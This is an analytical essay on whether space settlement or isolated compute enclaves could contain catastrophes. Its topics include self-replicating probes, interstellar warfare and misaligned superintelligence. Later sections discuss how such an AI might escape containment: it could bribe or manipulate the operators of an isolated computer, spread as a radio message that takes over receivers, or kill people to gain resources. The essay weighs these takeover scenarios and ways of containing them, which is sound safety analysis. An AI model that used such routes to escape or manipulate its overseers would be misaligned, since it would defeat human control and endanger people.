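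Buhler expects selection within a civilisation to be much stronger than selection between civilisations, unless a civilisation's values become fixed early, because there is more room for variety and competition. In a reply to a reader, he imagines people who want to expand regardless of the risk competing with people who will expand only safely. If the two groups race separately, he expects the first to win, other things being equal. If the cautious people join the faster project instead, he expects those who push hard for safety to slow it down and lose their influence.

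Others think the effect could be weak. One reader said it needs many different groups competing for a long time, with the successful ones multiplying. Another suggested that if ships could travel at nearly the speed of light, even mildly expansionist civilisations would spread almost as fast as extreme ones. The same would be true of cautious settlements if they spent most of their time travelling. On flights of 1,000 light years at nearly light speed, an extra century at each stop would reduce a lineage's average speed by about 8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the earlier example. After 12 generations, though, the cautious lineage would still be a generation behind.

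Buhler also describes an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that many values would lead to nearly the same behaviour during a race. People who wanted a galaxy full of happy lives could settle it as fast as people who cared only about expansion, and pursue happiness afterwards. But caution is harder to postpone, because a group that needs a dangerous technology to keep up must accept the danger during the race, when an accident could still destroy it. If the technology has nothing to do with travel, as with most virus research, a group could ban it from the start and lose little speed.

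### Could early rules or fixed values change the outcome?

Hanson's race depends on empty sites going to whoever arrives first. If settlers agreed in advance who would own each site, and could enforce the agreement, arriving early would bring no extra territory. A limit on founding rates would also reduce the advantage of speed. In the example above, if no settlement could found more than two others per thousand years, reckless settlements would grow at a rate of 1.0 on open territory and prudent ones at 1.9. Prudent settlements would then outcompete reckless ones at the frontier as well as in the interior.

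Enforcement would be easiest early on. Hanson argues that while the region around Earth is growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions after anyone who breaks away, but that this advantage fades as its growth slows. If a group left at an average of 10 per cent of the speed of light and pursuers followed 1,000 years later at 11 per cent, the pursuers would need another 10,000 years to catch up. If both had the same top speed, the pursuers might never catch up. The crucial period for coordination therefore lasts from when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible until enough different groups are far enough away.

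Fixing values that favour slow settlement before that point would also prevent the race. Hanson describes an extreme case in which a central government keeps every colonist's character nearly the same for a million years, and each colonist prevents neighbours and descendants from changing. But if a civilisation fixed the wrong attitude to a dangerous technology, each new colony would repeat the same mistake, and there would be no prudent settlements for selection to favour.

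## Could self-replicating machines or weapons reach every settlement?

A virus that escapes from a laboratory needs a passenger or a crate to carry it to the next settlement, so a long journey and a closed port can stop it. A replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from local materials, might not need a carrier. If each copy includes an engine, the machines can cross space by themselves and multiply along the way. Lasers and fast projectiles can also cross space without a carrier.

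### How fast could replicators multiply?

If a population of machines doubles every τ, one machine becomes 2^(*t*/τ) machines after time *t*. The energy supply limits how short τ can be. Suppose it takes 100 megajoules to turn a kilogram of rock into a kilogram of working machine, and each kilogram of machine collects 10 watts of sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The machines then need about 116 days to collect enough energy to double. A hundred times farther from the Sun, sunlight is 10,000 times weaker and a doubling takes about 3,200 years.

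A one-tonne seed that doubled every 116 days would grow to the mass of Mercury in about 22 years. Halfway through, the machines would weigh only about as much as an asteroid three kilometres wide, so people might easily overlook them. By the end, they would be collecting nearly 1 per cent of the Sun's output, and after seven more doublings they would be collecting all of it.

A shortage of one ingredient could stop the machines much earlier. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that machines could turn asteroid material into solar collectors within days or weeks, and that a rare material, perhaps one needed for onboard computers, is more likely to limit the rate. For example, if copper made up a thousandth of each machine but only a ten-thousandth of the rock, the machines could convert at most a tenth of the rock.

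Waste heat also limits a swarm of replicators on a living planet. In the best-known scenario, often called grey goo, microscopic replicators consume plants and animals. In a 2000 paper on the limits of this process, Freitas called it "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the whole biosphere. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, by the astronomer Wright and three colleagues, cites his paper and gives a figure that helps to show the heat limit. If people generated as much heat on Earth as the planet receives from the Sun, its temperature would rise by about 50 degrees.

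The Earth's living things contain roughly a million billion kilograms of dry matter. If replicators gave off 100 megajoules for each kilogram they consumed, consuming it all in ten days would release about as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun in that time. Spread over five months, the extra heat would be about 6 per cent of absorbed sunlight, enough to warm the planet by about four degrees if it continued. Spread over ten years, the equivalent warming would be less than 0.2 degrees. The faster a swarm worked, then, the easier it would be to detect and the less time there would be to fight it.

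### From one planet to many stars

Once the machines have used up the material around them, only those at the edge of the swarm can keep multiplying, and the speed of the spread then depends mainly on travel time. Suppose stars are five light years apart, probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and a probe needs ten years at each star to build its successors. Each step takes 60 years, 50 of them in flight. If building took one year instead of ten, the swarm would advance only about 18 per cent faster.

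After 10,000 years, the probes would have reached a sphere about 830 light years in radius, which contains some ten million stars. If their number had instead doubled with every 60-year step, there would be about 10^50 of them, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

Wright and colleagues discuss an absolute limit of this kind, which McInnes named the light cage. If a civilisation needs a territory whose volume grows at a constant rate *g*, the edge must eventually move faster than light. That happens at a radius of

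*R* = 3*c*/*g*

where *c* is the speed of light. For growth of 1 per cent a year, the limit is 300 light years. For machines that double every 116 days, it is about 1.4 light years, a third of the way to the nearest star.

Even slow travel would be enough to fill a galaxy. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe could cross the Milky Way in about a million years. Wright and colleagues also consider ships that travel at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, about as fast as probes people have already launched. They estimate that settlers would fill the galaxy in 100 million to a billion years, even if each settlement launched only one ship every 10,000 years. Stars drift past one another at about the same speed as these ships, so each settled system keeps getting new neighbours. A belt of empty systems around an infected region would not contain replicators forever, because infected stars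 would drift through it.

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), according to Wright and colleagues, Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation could populate whole groups of galaxies in much less time than the age of the universe. Launch energy would be a small obstacle for anyone who controlled a star. A one-tonne probe at half the speed of light has about 1.4 × 10^19 joules of kinetic energy, and the Sun emits enough energy in one second to launch nearly 30 million of them, or nearly 300,000 at 1 per cent efficiency. The probes would also need a way to brake, which this calculation leaves out.

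### Would an accident spread as far as an attack?

An accidental replicator can spread only as far as it has materials and transport. A runaway mining machine with no engine could consume its asteroid but go no further. Replicators that feed on plants could destroy every settlement on Earth but would have nothing to consume on the surface of Mars. The chance of accidents like these spreading between planets is close to zero, as long as nobody ships contaminated cargo.

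A replicator designed for attack would have an engine, sensors and weapons, and could use many different materials. Distance would only delay its arrival, and the chance of spillover would depend on whether the settlements could defend themselves.

Self-replicating exploration probes would be designed to travel and copy themselves, so a fault would not have to give them either ability. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, cites a warning that badly programmed probes could mutate over time and return to tear the solar system apart. Suppose one copy in a billion has a fault that makes it dangerous without stopping it from reproducing. Making ten million copies would carry about a 1 per cent chance of producing such a fault, while making ten billion would almost certainly produce one. Engineers could make each probe check its program against those of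 several others before building a copy. They could also limit the number of generations, though the generation counter could fail too.

### Is one hostile probe enough?

The science fiction writer Charlie Stross, whom Stone quotes, argues that a single malicious civilisation could make the galaxy uninhabitable for all the others. It would send out one probe with instructions to copy itself, build lasers powered by stars, and fire at any planet that showed signs of technology. The Sun's whole output, focused on the Earth, would deliver enough energy to tear the planet apart in about a week.

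Stone, a PhD student when he wrote the post, is certain that self-replicating machines are possible and gives them a 75 per cent chance of ending a galactic civilisation once someone releases them. He calls these figures his best guesses. He counts a civilisation as ended if it permanently loses most of its potential, so the machines would not have to kill everyone. He thinks the most likely motive for releasing them is a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale.

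Stone's main argument is that destruction eventually outpaces defence. He points out that people created today's countries over thousands of years, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. But nuclear missiles cross distances of a few thousand kilometres, so they are weak evidence about weapons that need years to arrive. Stone also cannot imagine a defence against a probe that observes its target's defences and redesigns itself to beat them. In a footnote, he admits that most people he has talked to about this disagree with him.

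One of them, Lukas Finnveden, replied to the post in June 2025. He notes that Stross describes probes killing civilisations before they become advanced, and argues that an advanced civilisation could probably watch for replicators and destroy their weapons before they became too dangerous. Stone makes a similar distinction in a footnote. Probes that already occupied the galaxy could destroy each new civilisation as it appeared, but a probe released among well-defended star systems might not threaten them. The outcome may therefore depend on whether people or hostile machines settle most of the stars first.

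Finnveden's reply depends on early detection. Suppose a settlement can destroy *D* tonnes of replicators a day, and the replicators grow at a rate *g* per day. The settlement can win only if the swarm weighs less than *D*/*g* when the fighting starts. If it can destroy 1,000 tonnes a day and the swarm doubles every 116 days, the limit is about 167,000 tonnes, which a one-tonne seed would reach in five and a half years. Doubling its firepower would give the settlement only another 116 days to find the swarm. Finding the swarm a year earlier would help about as much as multiplying its firepower by nine.

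Wright and colleagues give another reason to doubt that machines could destroy all life in a galaxy. Colonies on the far side would have millions of years to develop better technology before the machines arrived. If the machines travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, a colony 100,000 light years away would have about 900,000 years to prepare after seeing the launch, but one five light years away would have only 45. The attack might therefore destroy thousands of nearby settlements even if it never reached them all.

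This argument also assumes that technology keeps improving. If every civilisation has already discovered everything useful, a colony can use a million extra years to build defences, but its weapons will be no better than the attackers'.

Wright and colleagues allow an exception for machines that can adapt as fast as their targets. They point out that such machines would themselves be a civilisation that fills the galaxy, so their existence would not resolve the Fermi paradox, but the machines could still destroy settlements. Building them would take a very capable designer, perhaps a misaligned superintelligence.

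### Does distance favour the attacker or the defender?

Conditions are offence-dominant if attacking a settlement takes fewer resources than protecting it, and defence-dominant if attacking takes more. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, imagines a war between two civilisations that each use most of their own galaxy's energy. He concludes that if both are equally capable and alert, the attacker must use far more resources than the defender and is very unlikely to wipe the defender out. Millidge says he is not a physicist and could be wrong about details.

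A laser looks like the ideal surprise weapon because nothing can warn the target before the light arrives. But the attacker sees only where the target used to be, and has to guess where it will be when the beam gets there. The beam also spreads. If *L* is the distance, λ the wavelength and *D* now the width of the mirror that focuses the beam, the radius of the spot is about

*r* = 1.22λ*L*/*D*

The table compares two targets for a laser on Earth that uses a one-kilometre-wide mirror and infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre.

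| | Mars, at its average distance | The nearest star |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 225 million km | 4.2 light years |
| Age of the aiming information when the beam arrives | 25 minutes | 8.5 years |
| Radius of the beam at the target | 270 metres | 49,000 km |
| How far a target strays if it changes speed by 1 metre per second | 1.5 km | 270,000 km |
| Strength of a one-gigawatt beam compared with sunlight on Earth | 3 times | One ten-billionth |

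The beam's radius and the distance the target could have moved both grow in proportion to how far away the target is. At either distance, a habitat that changes its velocity by up to one metre per second in an unknown direction could be anywhere in a circle with about 30 times the beam's area. If the change could be up to 100 metres per second, the circle would have about 300,000 times the beam's area. Going farther away therefore helps mainly by weakening the beam and giving the target time to change course again.

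The attacker would need a laser about 32 billion times as powerful to make the beam as strong at the nearest star as it is at Mars. That much power is far beyond anything people can build now, but it is less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output, so beam spread would be little protection against an attacker who controlled a star.

A city on Mars could not dodge a laser, because astronomers can predict the planet's position. Stars also move so predictably that, as 80,000 Hours notes, a laser could hit one from another galaxy. Millidge therefore expects an alert civilisation to live in billions of small habitats on irregular orbits and to treat anything close to a star as expendable, although this would be less efficient. But Sharmake, another of Stone's readers, thinks a civilisation would be almost invulnerable once it had surrounded a star with energy collectors, unless current physics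 is badly wrong. Those collectors would be among the easiest targets for the lasers Millidge describes.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of Millidge's essay, argues that he greatly underestimates beam spread. Millidge suggests that a laser with an aperture thousands of kilometres wide could hit a spot a few hundred kilometres across from 2.5 million light years away. By the formula above, the beam from a 1,000-kilometre aperture would spread to a radius of about 29 million kilometres. To keep the radius to 300 kilometres, the attacker would need an array about 100 million kilometres wide, nearly as wide as Mercury's orbit. The critique puts the required width at least a thousand times higher, but its formula gives that result only for much longer wavelengths. It still agrees that defence probably wins between galaxies, partly because poor focus hurts the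 attacker.

### Projectiles that can steer

A projectile can correct its aim on the way, so small changes of course are much less useful against it. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, a one-kilogram object carries as much energy as about 28 megatons of TNT. But it arrives after the light from its launch. If it travels at speed *v* over a distance *L*, a defender who sees the launch has a warning time of

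*L*/*v* − *L*/*c*

An object launched at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 83 seconds after the light from its launch if it travelled between Earth and Mars at their average distance, and nearly six months after if it came from the nearest star. At 99 per cent, these delays fall to about eight seconds and 16 days.

An attacker might also hide the launch and keep the projectile cold and dark. If the first light the defender sees left the projectile when it was one light hour away, the projectile will arrive less than seven minutes after that light. Millidge thinks defenders could place sensors far from home and spread dust along likely routes, which would damage projectiles and make them easier to see.

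Defenders can use lasers to blind a projectile's sensors and push it off course by vaporising part of its surface, without having to destroy it. The critique of Millidge objects to the energy required, which it estimates at about 10^20 joules for a million-tonne projectile. But at 90 per cent of the speed of light, that projectile would carry about 10^26 joules, so the defender would use about a millionth as much energy as the attacker. Lack of warning and the number of projectiles seem more serious problems. Millidge thinks lasers powered by a star could deal with hundreds or thousands of projectiles a second, but that a galaxy-wide attacker could send trillions.

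Replicators could also remove the long flight that gives defenders their warning. In one of the critique's scenarios, a single probe reaches the target's system and builds thousands of projectiles there, which then have to travel only light minutes or light hours. The best time to stop such an attack would be when the first probe arrived, because braking could reveal it. To stop from a tenth of the speed of light over one year, a one-tonne probe would have to shed energy at an average rate of about 14 gigawatts, the output of more than a dozen large power stations. Telescopes might detect this in a well-watched system, but nobody would be there to detect it in an empty one.

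An invasion fleet would have the same problem on a larger scale. Millidge notes that it would have to carry its braking fuel, and that its exhaust would point towards the defenders, possibly for thousands of years. It would then have to fight people who already had factories and supplies nearby.

The first settlements will probably be much closer together than the ones Millidge considers. Branwen (2009), in *Colder wars*, argues that surprise asteroid attacks within a solar system would be hard to detect and could come from many directions. The victims might be unable to strike back or even identify the attacker. The forum post *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* claims that Earth and Mars could each destroy the other without warning, and that neither could defend itself.

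That claim is too strong, at least for asteroids. At 20 kilometres per second, an asteroid would need about four months to cover the average distance between Earth and Mars, and a planet with good telescopes might see it in time to deflect it. Still, planets cannot move out of the way, and there are only a few of them. Offence may well have the advantage among a handful of settlements around one star, while defence seems more likely to win among many alert ones spread between stars, though nobody has fought a war at either scale. Finnveden puts the chance of offence dominance below 50 per cent, but he is not very confident because he relies on one argument, that targets can move unpredictably.

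### What would happen to settlements without defences?

Stone estimates that the spillover chance for a hostile replicator is 75 per cent, which would give a civilisation only about a 6 per cent chance of surviving two separate releases. If Finnveden and Millidge are right, the spillover chance is much lower, provided that some settlements are well prepared. If Wright and colleagues are right, it falls as the civilisation spreads out, although each attack could still kill a great many people.

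But a low chance of spillover would not necessarily protect prudent settlements. Suppose six of ten settlements have strong defences and four have given up the dangerous technology those defences require. If an attack reaches all ten, each defended settlement has a 5 per cent chance of dying and each undefended one has an 80 per cent chance. If their fates are independent, the chance of losing all ten is less than one in 100 million. But on average only about one of the four undefended settlements survives, and their share of the total falls from 40 per cent to about 12 per cent, even if a settlement that kept the technology caused the attack.

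A settlement could avoid some of this danger by banning replicators while keeping telescopes and lasers, but its neighbours would have to accept that a laser able to deflect a projectile could also attack them. A fixed number of lasers might still lose to a swarm that kept doubling, and perhaps only defensive machines that also multiplied could keep up.

Relying on better-armed neighbours would work only over short distances. A radio call from Mars reaches Earth within minutes. If help then takes six months to arrive, a swarm that doubles every 116 days will have grown about threefold. A call from the nearest star would reach Earth only after the swarm had grown about 10,000-fold. A prudent settlement that far away would need its own defences, possibly including replicators in sealed storage, and an accident could start there too.

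## Would a misaligned superintelligence stay where it was built?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, met Elon Musk at a conference in 2012 and later visited him at the SpaceX rocket factory. Musk told him that going to Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might become more intelligent than people and decide to get rid of them. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon afterwards he invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. This account comes from *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), which quotes Hassabis about the visit. Isaacson also interviewed Musk.

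The story's best-known line, Hassabis's warning that AI could follow people to Mars, is missing from Isaacson's version but appears in others. In the journalist Maureen Dowd's account, carried in Financial Advisor's *Elon Musk Takes On AI*, Musk raised the danger himself and called Mars a bolt-hole in case AI turned on people. Hassabis replied that it would simply follow them there. Gizmodo quotes a New York Times version in which Hassabis said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow. The accounts disagree about who first raised the danger from AI.

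Musk has given different answers since. In October 2014, he said that Mars would not be a good escape from dangerous AI because the catastrophe would probably follow people into space (Geier, 2014, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*). In 2023, he told Isaacson that the approach of AI made getting to Mars "far more pressing". In an interview reported by UnHerd (2025), the investor Peter Thiel claims that in 2024 Musk stopped believing in Mars as a refuge and now says there is nowhere to go. Yet in the 2026 posts on Mars, Musk again argued that the difficulty of the journey reduces the risk.

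Hassabis's reply fits Ord's judgement that the danger from misaligned AI is almost completely correlated between planets. A misaligned superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than people and pursues aims its makers did not intend. To destroy a settlement on another planet, it would have to be able to get there, have a reason to go, and win when it arrived. If each of these has a 95 per cent chance, the chance that it destroys any given settlement is about 86 per cent.

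If nine other settlements each independently faced an 86 per cent chance of destruction, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one survived. But all nine would face the same AI. If it had the means and the motive to destroy one, it would probably have both for the rest, so the chance of losing all nine could be close to 86 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

### Signals and probes

An AI could cross space fastest as a signal. An AI of two trillion bytes, enough to store a trillion numbers at two bytes each, could be sent over a link of 100 million bits a second in less than two days, and the first bits would reach Mars within 22 minutes. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a 2025 forum post, suggests that a misaligned superintelligence would spread through the universe by radio, because it is faster than any ship, and would send other civilisations a virus that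 let the whole AI download itself and take over.

The post proposes that people broadcast a warning while they still control their transmitters. This could also help settlements, since a warning travels as fast as a malicious message. If people on Earth sent one an hour before they lost control, a settlement would have an hour to turn off its receivers. It would have to ignore every later message, including an all-clear, because the AI could fake one.

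A signal does nothing unless someone receives it and either runs any software in it or acts on the words. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) considers whether receivers could make a message safe first. The paper is about messages from aliens, but most of its reasoning also applies to messages from a planet that an AI has taken over.

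People can print a short text or a simple image and study it on paper, where only its meaning can do harm, for example by causing a panic. A long technical message usually needs a computer. If the sender has compressed it, the instructions for unpacking it are a program with far too many steps to carry out by hand. Even TeX, a system for typesetting equations, can run arbitrary programs, so a mathematical proof written in it could contain a virus.

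The obvious precaution is an isolated computer. Hippke and Learned imagine one on the Moon, with fusion bombs that its operators can set off remotely. They think the operators would be the weak point. An AI in the message might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10 per cent more computing power, or promise to save a guard's dying daughter. If the news spread, a cult might form and demand the AI's release. Since there would always be some chance of escape, Hippke and Learned conclude that the AI would get out eventually.

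That conclusion depends on people keeping the machine running. With a 1 per cent chance of escape each year, the AI would have about an even chance of getting out within 69 years, but only a 5 per cent chance within five. The operators could also destroy it after a week. Hippke and Learned show that nobody can be certain a complex message is safe, but they don't show that reading one would probably end in disaster. They consider the risk very small and strongly encourage people to read any message from aliens, because the benefits could be very large.

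Reading messages from Earth would be much riskier for a settlement that knew a hostile AI had taken over there. Unlike aliens, that AI would have detailed records of the settlement's languages, computers and residents. The settlement could destroy every message unread, but it would then lose software repairs and medical advice from any people who were still free. It would also have to stop its own residents from listening. If 99.999 per cent of people in a city of a million obeyed the ban, ten would still be listening.

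A superintelligence could send a physical probe even if the settlers turned off their receivers. A probe needs no air, food or return journey, and it can withstand much greater acceleration than human passengers. At 50 kilometres per second, it would cover the average distance between Earth and Mars in 52 days. If it could copy itself, one probe might be enough. It could also bring its own computers and transmitters and try to persuade the settlers after landing.

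But an AI might be able to kill everyone on Earth without being able to reach Mars. Suppose it released an engineered virus before it had enough robots to run the power stations. Its computers would fail soon after the people died, and a settlement months away would survive. Distance therefore gives more protection against an AI that wins by one well-planned attack than against one that also controls a working industry.

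### Would it have a reason to go?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with current methods will cause human extinction. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they address the hope that it would take the rest of space and leave people alone. Humans have plenty of land, but they still destroy chimpanzee habitat because they can use that land too. Similarly, they argue, an AI could take Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere, so leaving people alone would mean giving up a small amount of what it could use.

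More matter and energy would help with many aims. An AI that tried to prove as many theorems as possible could use more computers, and so could one that tried to check its count of paperclips. Speed could matter too. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argues that burning the Earth's living things for energy could help an AI launch its probes sooner, and so reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. He estimates from memory that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight collected on the same area. By that figure, the AI would gain about ten days. Mars has no forests, so this argument applies much less to a settlement there.

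Sunlight gives an AI a stronger reason to affect every planet. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the same website, points out that an AI that collected most of the Sun's energy would leave little light for Earth unless it deliberately let some through. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts to stay alive, about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Leaving Earth all its present sunlight would take about half a billionth of that output. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would not give up even the 800 gigawatts unless it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with the energy.

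Collectors around the Sun would also shade Mars and every habitat that depended on solar power. An AI could therefore destroy many settlements without attacking any of them. At the 116-day doubling time used earlier for replicators, a one-tonne seed could grow in about 24 years into a swarm that collected all the Sun's light. Settlements with nuclear power would last longer, but they would need fuel and other materials that the AI might also be using.

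An AI with modest aims might still treat distant people as a threat, because they could build a rival superintelligence. Even an AI that only wanted to keep one factory running would have a reason to prevent that. A settlement that had given up advanced computers would be less threatening, but it would also be less able to defend itself.

An AI with certain aims might leave remote settlements alone. If it valued each year's results half as much as the previous year's, a result ten years away would count for about a thousandth as much as one today, so it might never start a long voyage. An AI that cared slightly about people might spare them because this would take so few of its resources. It might also watch a settlement and destroy only its advanced computers. The residents would survive, but if the AI did this everywhere and forever, they might lose so much control over their future that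 the result would still count as a global catastrophe.

### Could a few isolated settlements survive?

The most direct challenge to Ord's view comes from Rendall's (2024) forum post *Space settlement and the time of perils*, which responds to Thorstad's doubts about settling space. Rendall accepts that vacuum decay might reach every settlement but questions whether misaligned AI would. He argues that an AI can spread as information only if somebody is there to receive it, and that not every settlement would keep in touch.

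Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and others might leave to protect humanity from extinction. Many would work hard to prevent contact with outsiders. Rendall admits that these efforts would probably not block all contact, since even totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at tricking people into listening. But some settlements could use a superintelligence of their own to block outside communication, and might then survive indefinitely. Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and live for a long time in Neolithic conditions. With enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

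The last step assumes that the settlements' fates are at least partly independent. If the AI would either find them all or ignore them all, 20 isolated settlements would be no more likely than one to leave a survivor.

Giving up technology would also be impossible in most places. Kai Williams, who commented on the post, thinks people could hardly live on another planet without technology at least as good as today's. A community on Mars that returned to the Stone Age would run out of air. Rendall's Neolithic survivors would need a planet where people could live without machines, and Earth is the only one known.

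Another commenter, titotal, objected that an AI whose goal was to kill people would not need a receiver. It could hunt the colonies down with automated killer probes, which are far easier to send than human colonies. Titotal also thought settlements beyond the solar system were so far in the future that humanity had only a small chance of surviving until then if existential risk was high.

Rendall largely accepted the point about interstellar travel and moved his example to ten settlements within the solar system. He replied that some of them might ban outside contact and enforce the ban well enough to be safe from anything that spreads as information. They could still be attacked, but he thought an AI or a human enemy would need strange motives to pursue settlements that had isolated themselves. The attacker would also have to project power over a huge distance, so the defenders might have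 the advantage if they could detect the attack early. He made an exception for settlements that had gone back to pre-modern conditions.

Titotal argued that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably do the same throughout the solar system, because the other planets are far less habitable and their settlements would be easier to destroy. Spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Titotal doubted that every misaligned AI would want to hunt down small groups of survivors, but noted that the same doubt applies on Earth. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Indian Ocean and refuse contact, would be no more of a nuisance to an AI than a colony on Pluto. If an AI would kill the Sentinelese because it needed every resource for computing, it might attack the colony for the same reason.

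Within the solar system, titotal has the better argument. For distance to help, an AI would need a motive strong enough to make it kill everyone on Earth, including the isolated Sentinelese, but too weak to justify a trip to Mars. Such motives are possible but are probably a small share of the dangerous ones. The difference in resources also makes Rendall's defensive advantage less useful. If industry were proportional to population, an AI that controlled the industry of eight billion people would have 8,000 times the resources of a Mars city of a million. That would be enough even if attacking took a thousand times as many resources as defending.

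### How much does a head start matter?

A settlement with its own superintelligence would have a much better chance, unless the hostile one was already far ahead. At a 2026 trial over the founding of OpenAI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence, which surpasses people at many tasks, would have a very big and growing advantage (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). He was talking about companies on one planet. An attacker would lose part of its lead while its machines travelled between planets, and especially between stars.

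Suppose the AI on Earth is a year ahead of one on Mars, and both double their capability every six months. The AI on Earth is then four times as capable. Probes that took 52 days to reach Mars would still be more than three times as advanced as the defences they met. Probes sent to the nearest star at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years, and if the defenders there had also started a year behind, the probes would arrive 41 years behind them. The attacker could send the probes better designs by radio, but these would take more than four years to arrive, so the defenders would still be about three years ahead. If both AIs had reached the limits of technology, the head start would make no difference to their designs, though the attacker might have used it to gather more resources.

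Within one solar system, whether a lone superintelligence can be contained depends mostly on its aims. It could probably destroy the other settlements if it had a reason to, so the chance that the catastrophe spreads is close to the chance that the AI has such a reason. Selection for prudence would hardly work, because an AI that wanted every resource would kill cautious and reckless settlements alike, and one that cared only about Earth would spare both.

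Containment is more plausible if other settlements already have aligned superintelligences, which pursue the aims their makers intended. According to Isaacson, Musk and Sam Altman used a similar idea when they planned OpenAI. They decided that many independent AI systems would be safer than a few controlled by large companies, because the many could check one another. But Stone, in a comment on Rendall's post, doubted that an aligned superintelligence could protect a galactic civilisation from a misaligned one, because he expects the means of destruction to outpace any defence. Rendall replied that most scholars of war who find the idea of an offence-defence balance useful believe it tends to favour defence.

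To illustrate the stakes in this disagreement, suppose ten settlements each build a superintelligence, and each AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of being misaligned.

| Assumption | Chance of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One misaligned AI can destroy everyone, whoever defends them | 65% |
| The first AI can always defeat the others | 10% |
| One aligned AI can protect every settlement | One in ten billion |

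The last figure is so low only because the failures are independent. If all ten settlements ran the same AI model, one flaw could make all ten misaligned, and the chance would be 10 per cent again.

Even when rivals contain the misaligned AI, selection favours settlements that took the risk of building a superintelligence and succeeded over those that refused to build one. A settlement that had banned superintelligence would survive only if a neighbour's AI protected it, and would have little say in how that AI behaved.

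A settlement many light years away has more time, but it may not have much warning. If an AI launched a probe from 100 light years away, the settlement would have 900 years' warning if the probe travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, but only about one year if it travelled at 99 per cent. A settlement that had banned advanced AI might manage to build defences in 900 years but probably not in one.

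The economist Wim Naudé considers AIs that distant alien civilisations might build, and suggests that people speed up their own AI development as a precaution. If a settlement has a 10 per cent chance of building a misaligned AI, following that advice makes sense only if it reduces the danger from outside by more than 10 percentage points. If every distant settlement followed it, a misaligned AI could also start in many more places.

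Distance could still limit the damage to one region, but most of the victims would be bystanders. Suppose 100 of 1,000 settlements take risks with AI, scattered at random among the others. One of them builds a misaligned superintelligence that destroys the nearest 50 settlements, including its makers', before defenders stop it. On average, about 44 of those destroyed would be prudent and six reckless. The reckless share of the survivors would fall only from 10 to 9.9 per cent, so it would take a great many such disasters to make prudence much more common.

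Selection for prudence also depends on prudent settlers refilling the places that disasters empty. A virus that kills everyone in a settlement eventually runs out of hosts, but a superintelligence could keep running and hold the territory, keeping prudent neighbours out and leaving them in danger. If the AI had a 1 per cent chance of breaking through the defences around it each century, those defences would have only a 37 per cent chance of holding for 10,000 years.

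## Could separate compute enclaves confine an AI disaster?

Once an AI controls a planet, its neighbours have to contain it for as long as it lasts. It might be easier to keep dangerous AI work inside a compute enclave from the start. A company could build one in a warehouse, without spacecraft or a self-sufficient city. If the AI inside went wrong, the company would lose that enclave and the others would keep running.

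An enclave isolates its computers but doesn't isolate the people who work there. If its AI designed a virus and an employee made it, the disease would spread through the city outside as easily as any other. Enclaves can therefore help only with harm that spreads through computers, or that people can stop before it leaves the building.

### What would enclaves have to stop sharing?

Suppose a company runs one data centre in Norway and another in Chile, more than 10,000 kilometres apart. Both run the same AI model and install the same updates, and the same engineers can log in to either. The distance would protect the Chilean site from a fire at the Norwegian one, but a flaw in the model would affect both.

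The table lists what two enclaves might share. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves.

| Shared by both enclaves | How a failure could affect both | Would distance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Network links | An AI or a computer virus copies itself across | No |
| Power | One blackout stops the computers and the alarms | Yes, if the power grids are separate |
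| Staff | One person carries files between them or opens both to an intruder | Partly |
| Hardware supply | Chips from the same factory have the same flaw | No |
| Software | A faulty update reaches both on the same day | No |
| Model weights | Both run the same AI, with the same faults | No |
| Training methods | Two separately trained models learn the same fault | No |

Cutting a cable is easy, but the measures in the later rows of the table require much greater sacrifices. An enclave that refuses its neighbours' updates also misses their security fixes. One that avoids their training methods must develop its own, and its models will probably be worse for years. The operators would be under constant pressure to borrow whatever worked elsewhere.

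### From sealed laboratories to orbit

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed something similar, a sealed assembler lab, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that build things atom by atom. A researcher could build anything inside the lab, even a machine designed to be dangerous, and only information could get out. A later chapter on accidents and abuse, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, explains why the walls could be so effective. A wall one centimetre thick is 10,000 times the width of a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across, so the equivalent wall for a person two metres tall would be 20 kilometres thick. A spark of static electricity would also burn up the machine.

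The chapter adds that a researcher in Texas could run experiments in a secure laboratory in Maine over a communications network. This works for tiny machines because the measurements sent to Texas, unlike the machines, cannot destroy a forest. An AI, however, is itself information, and so is nearly everything people want from it.

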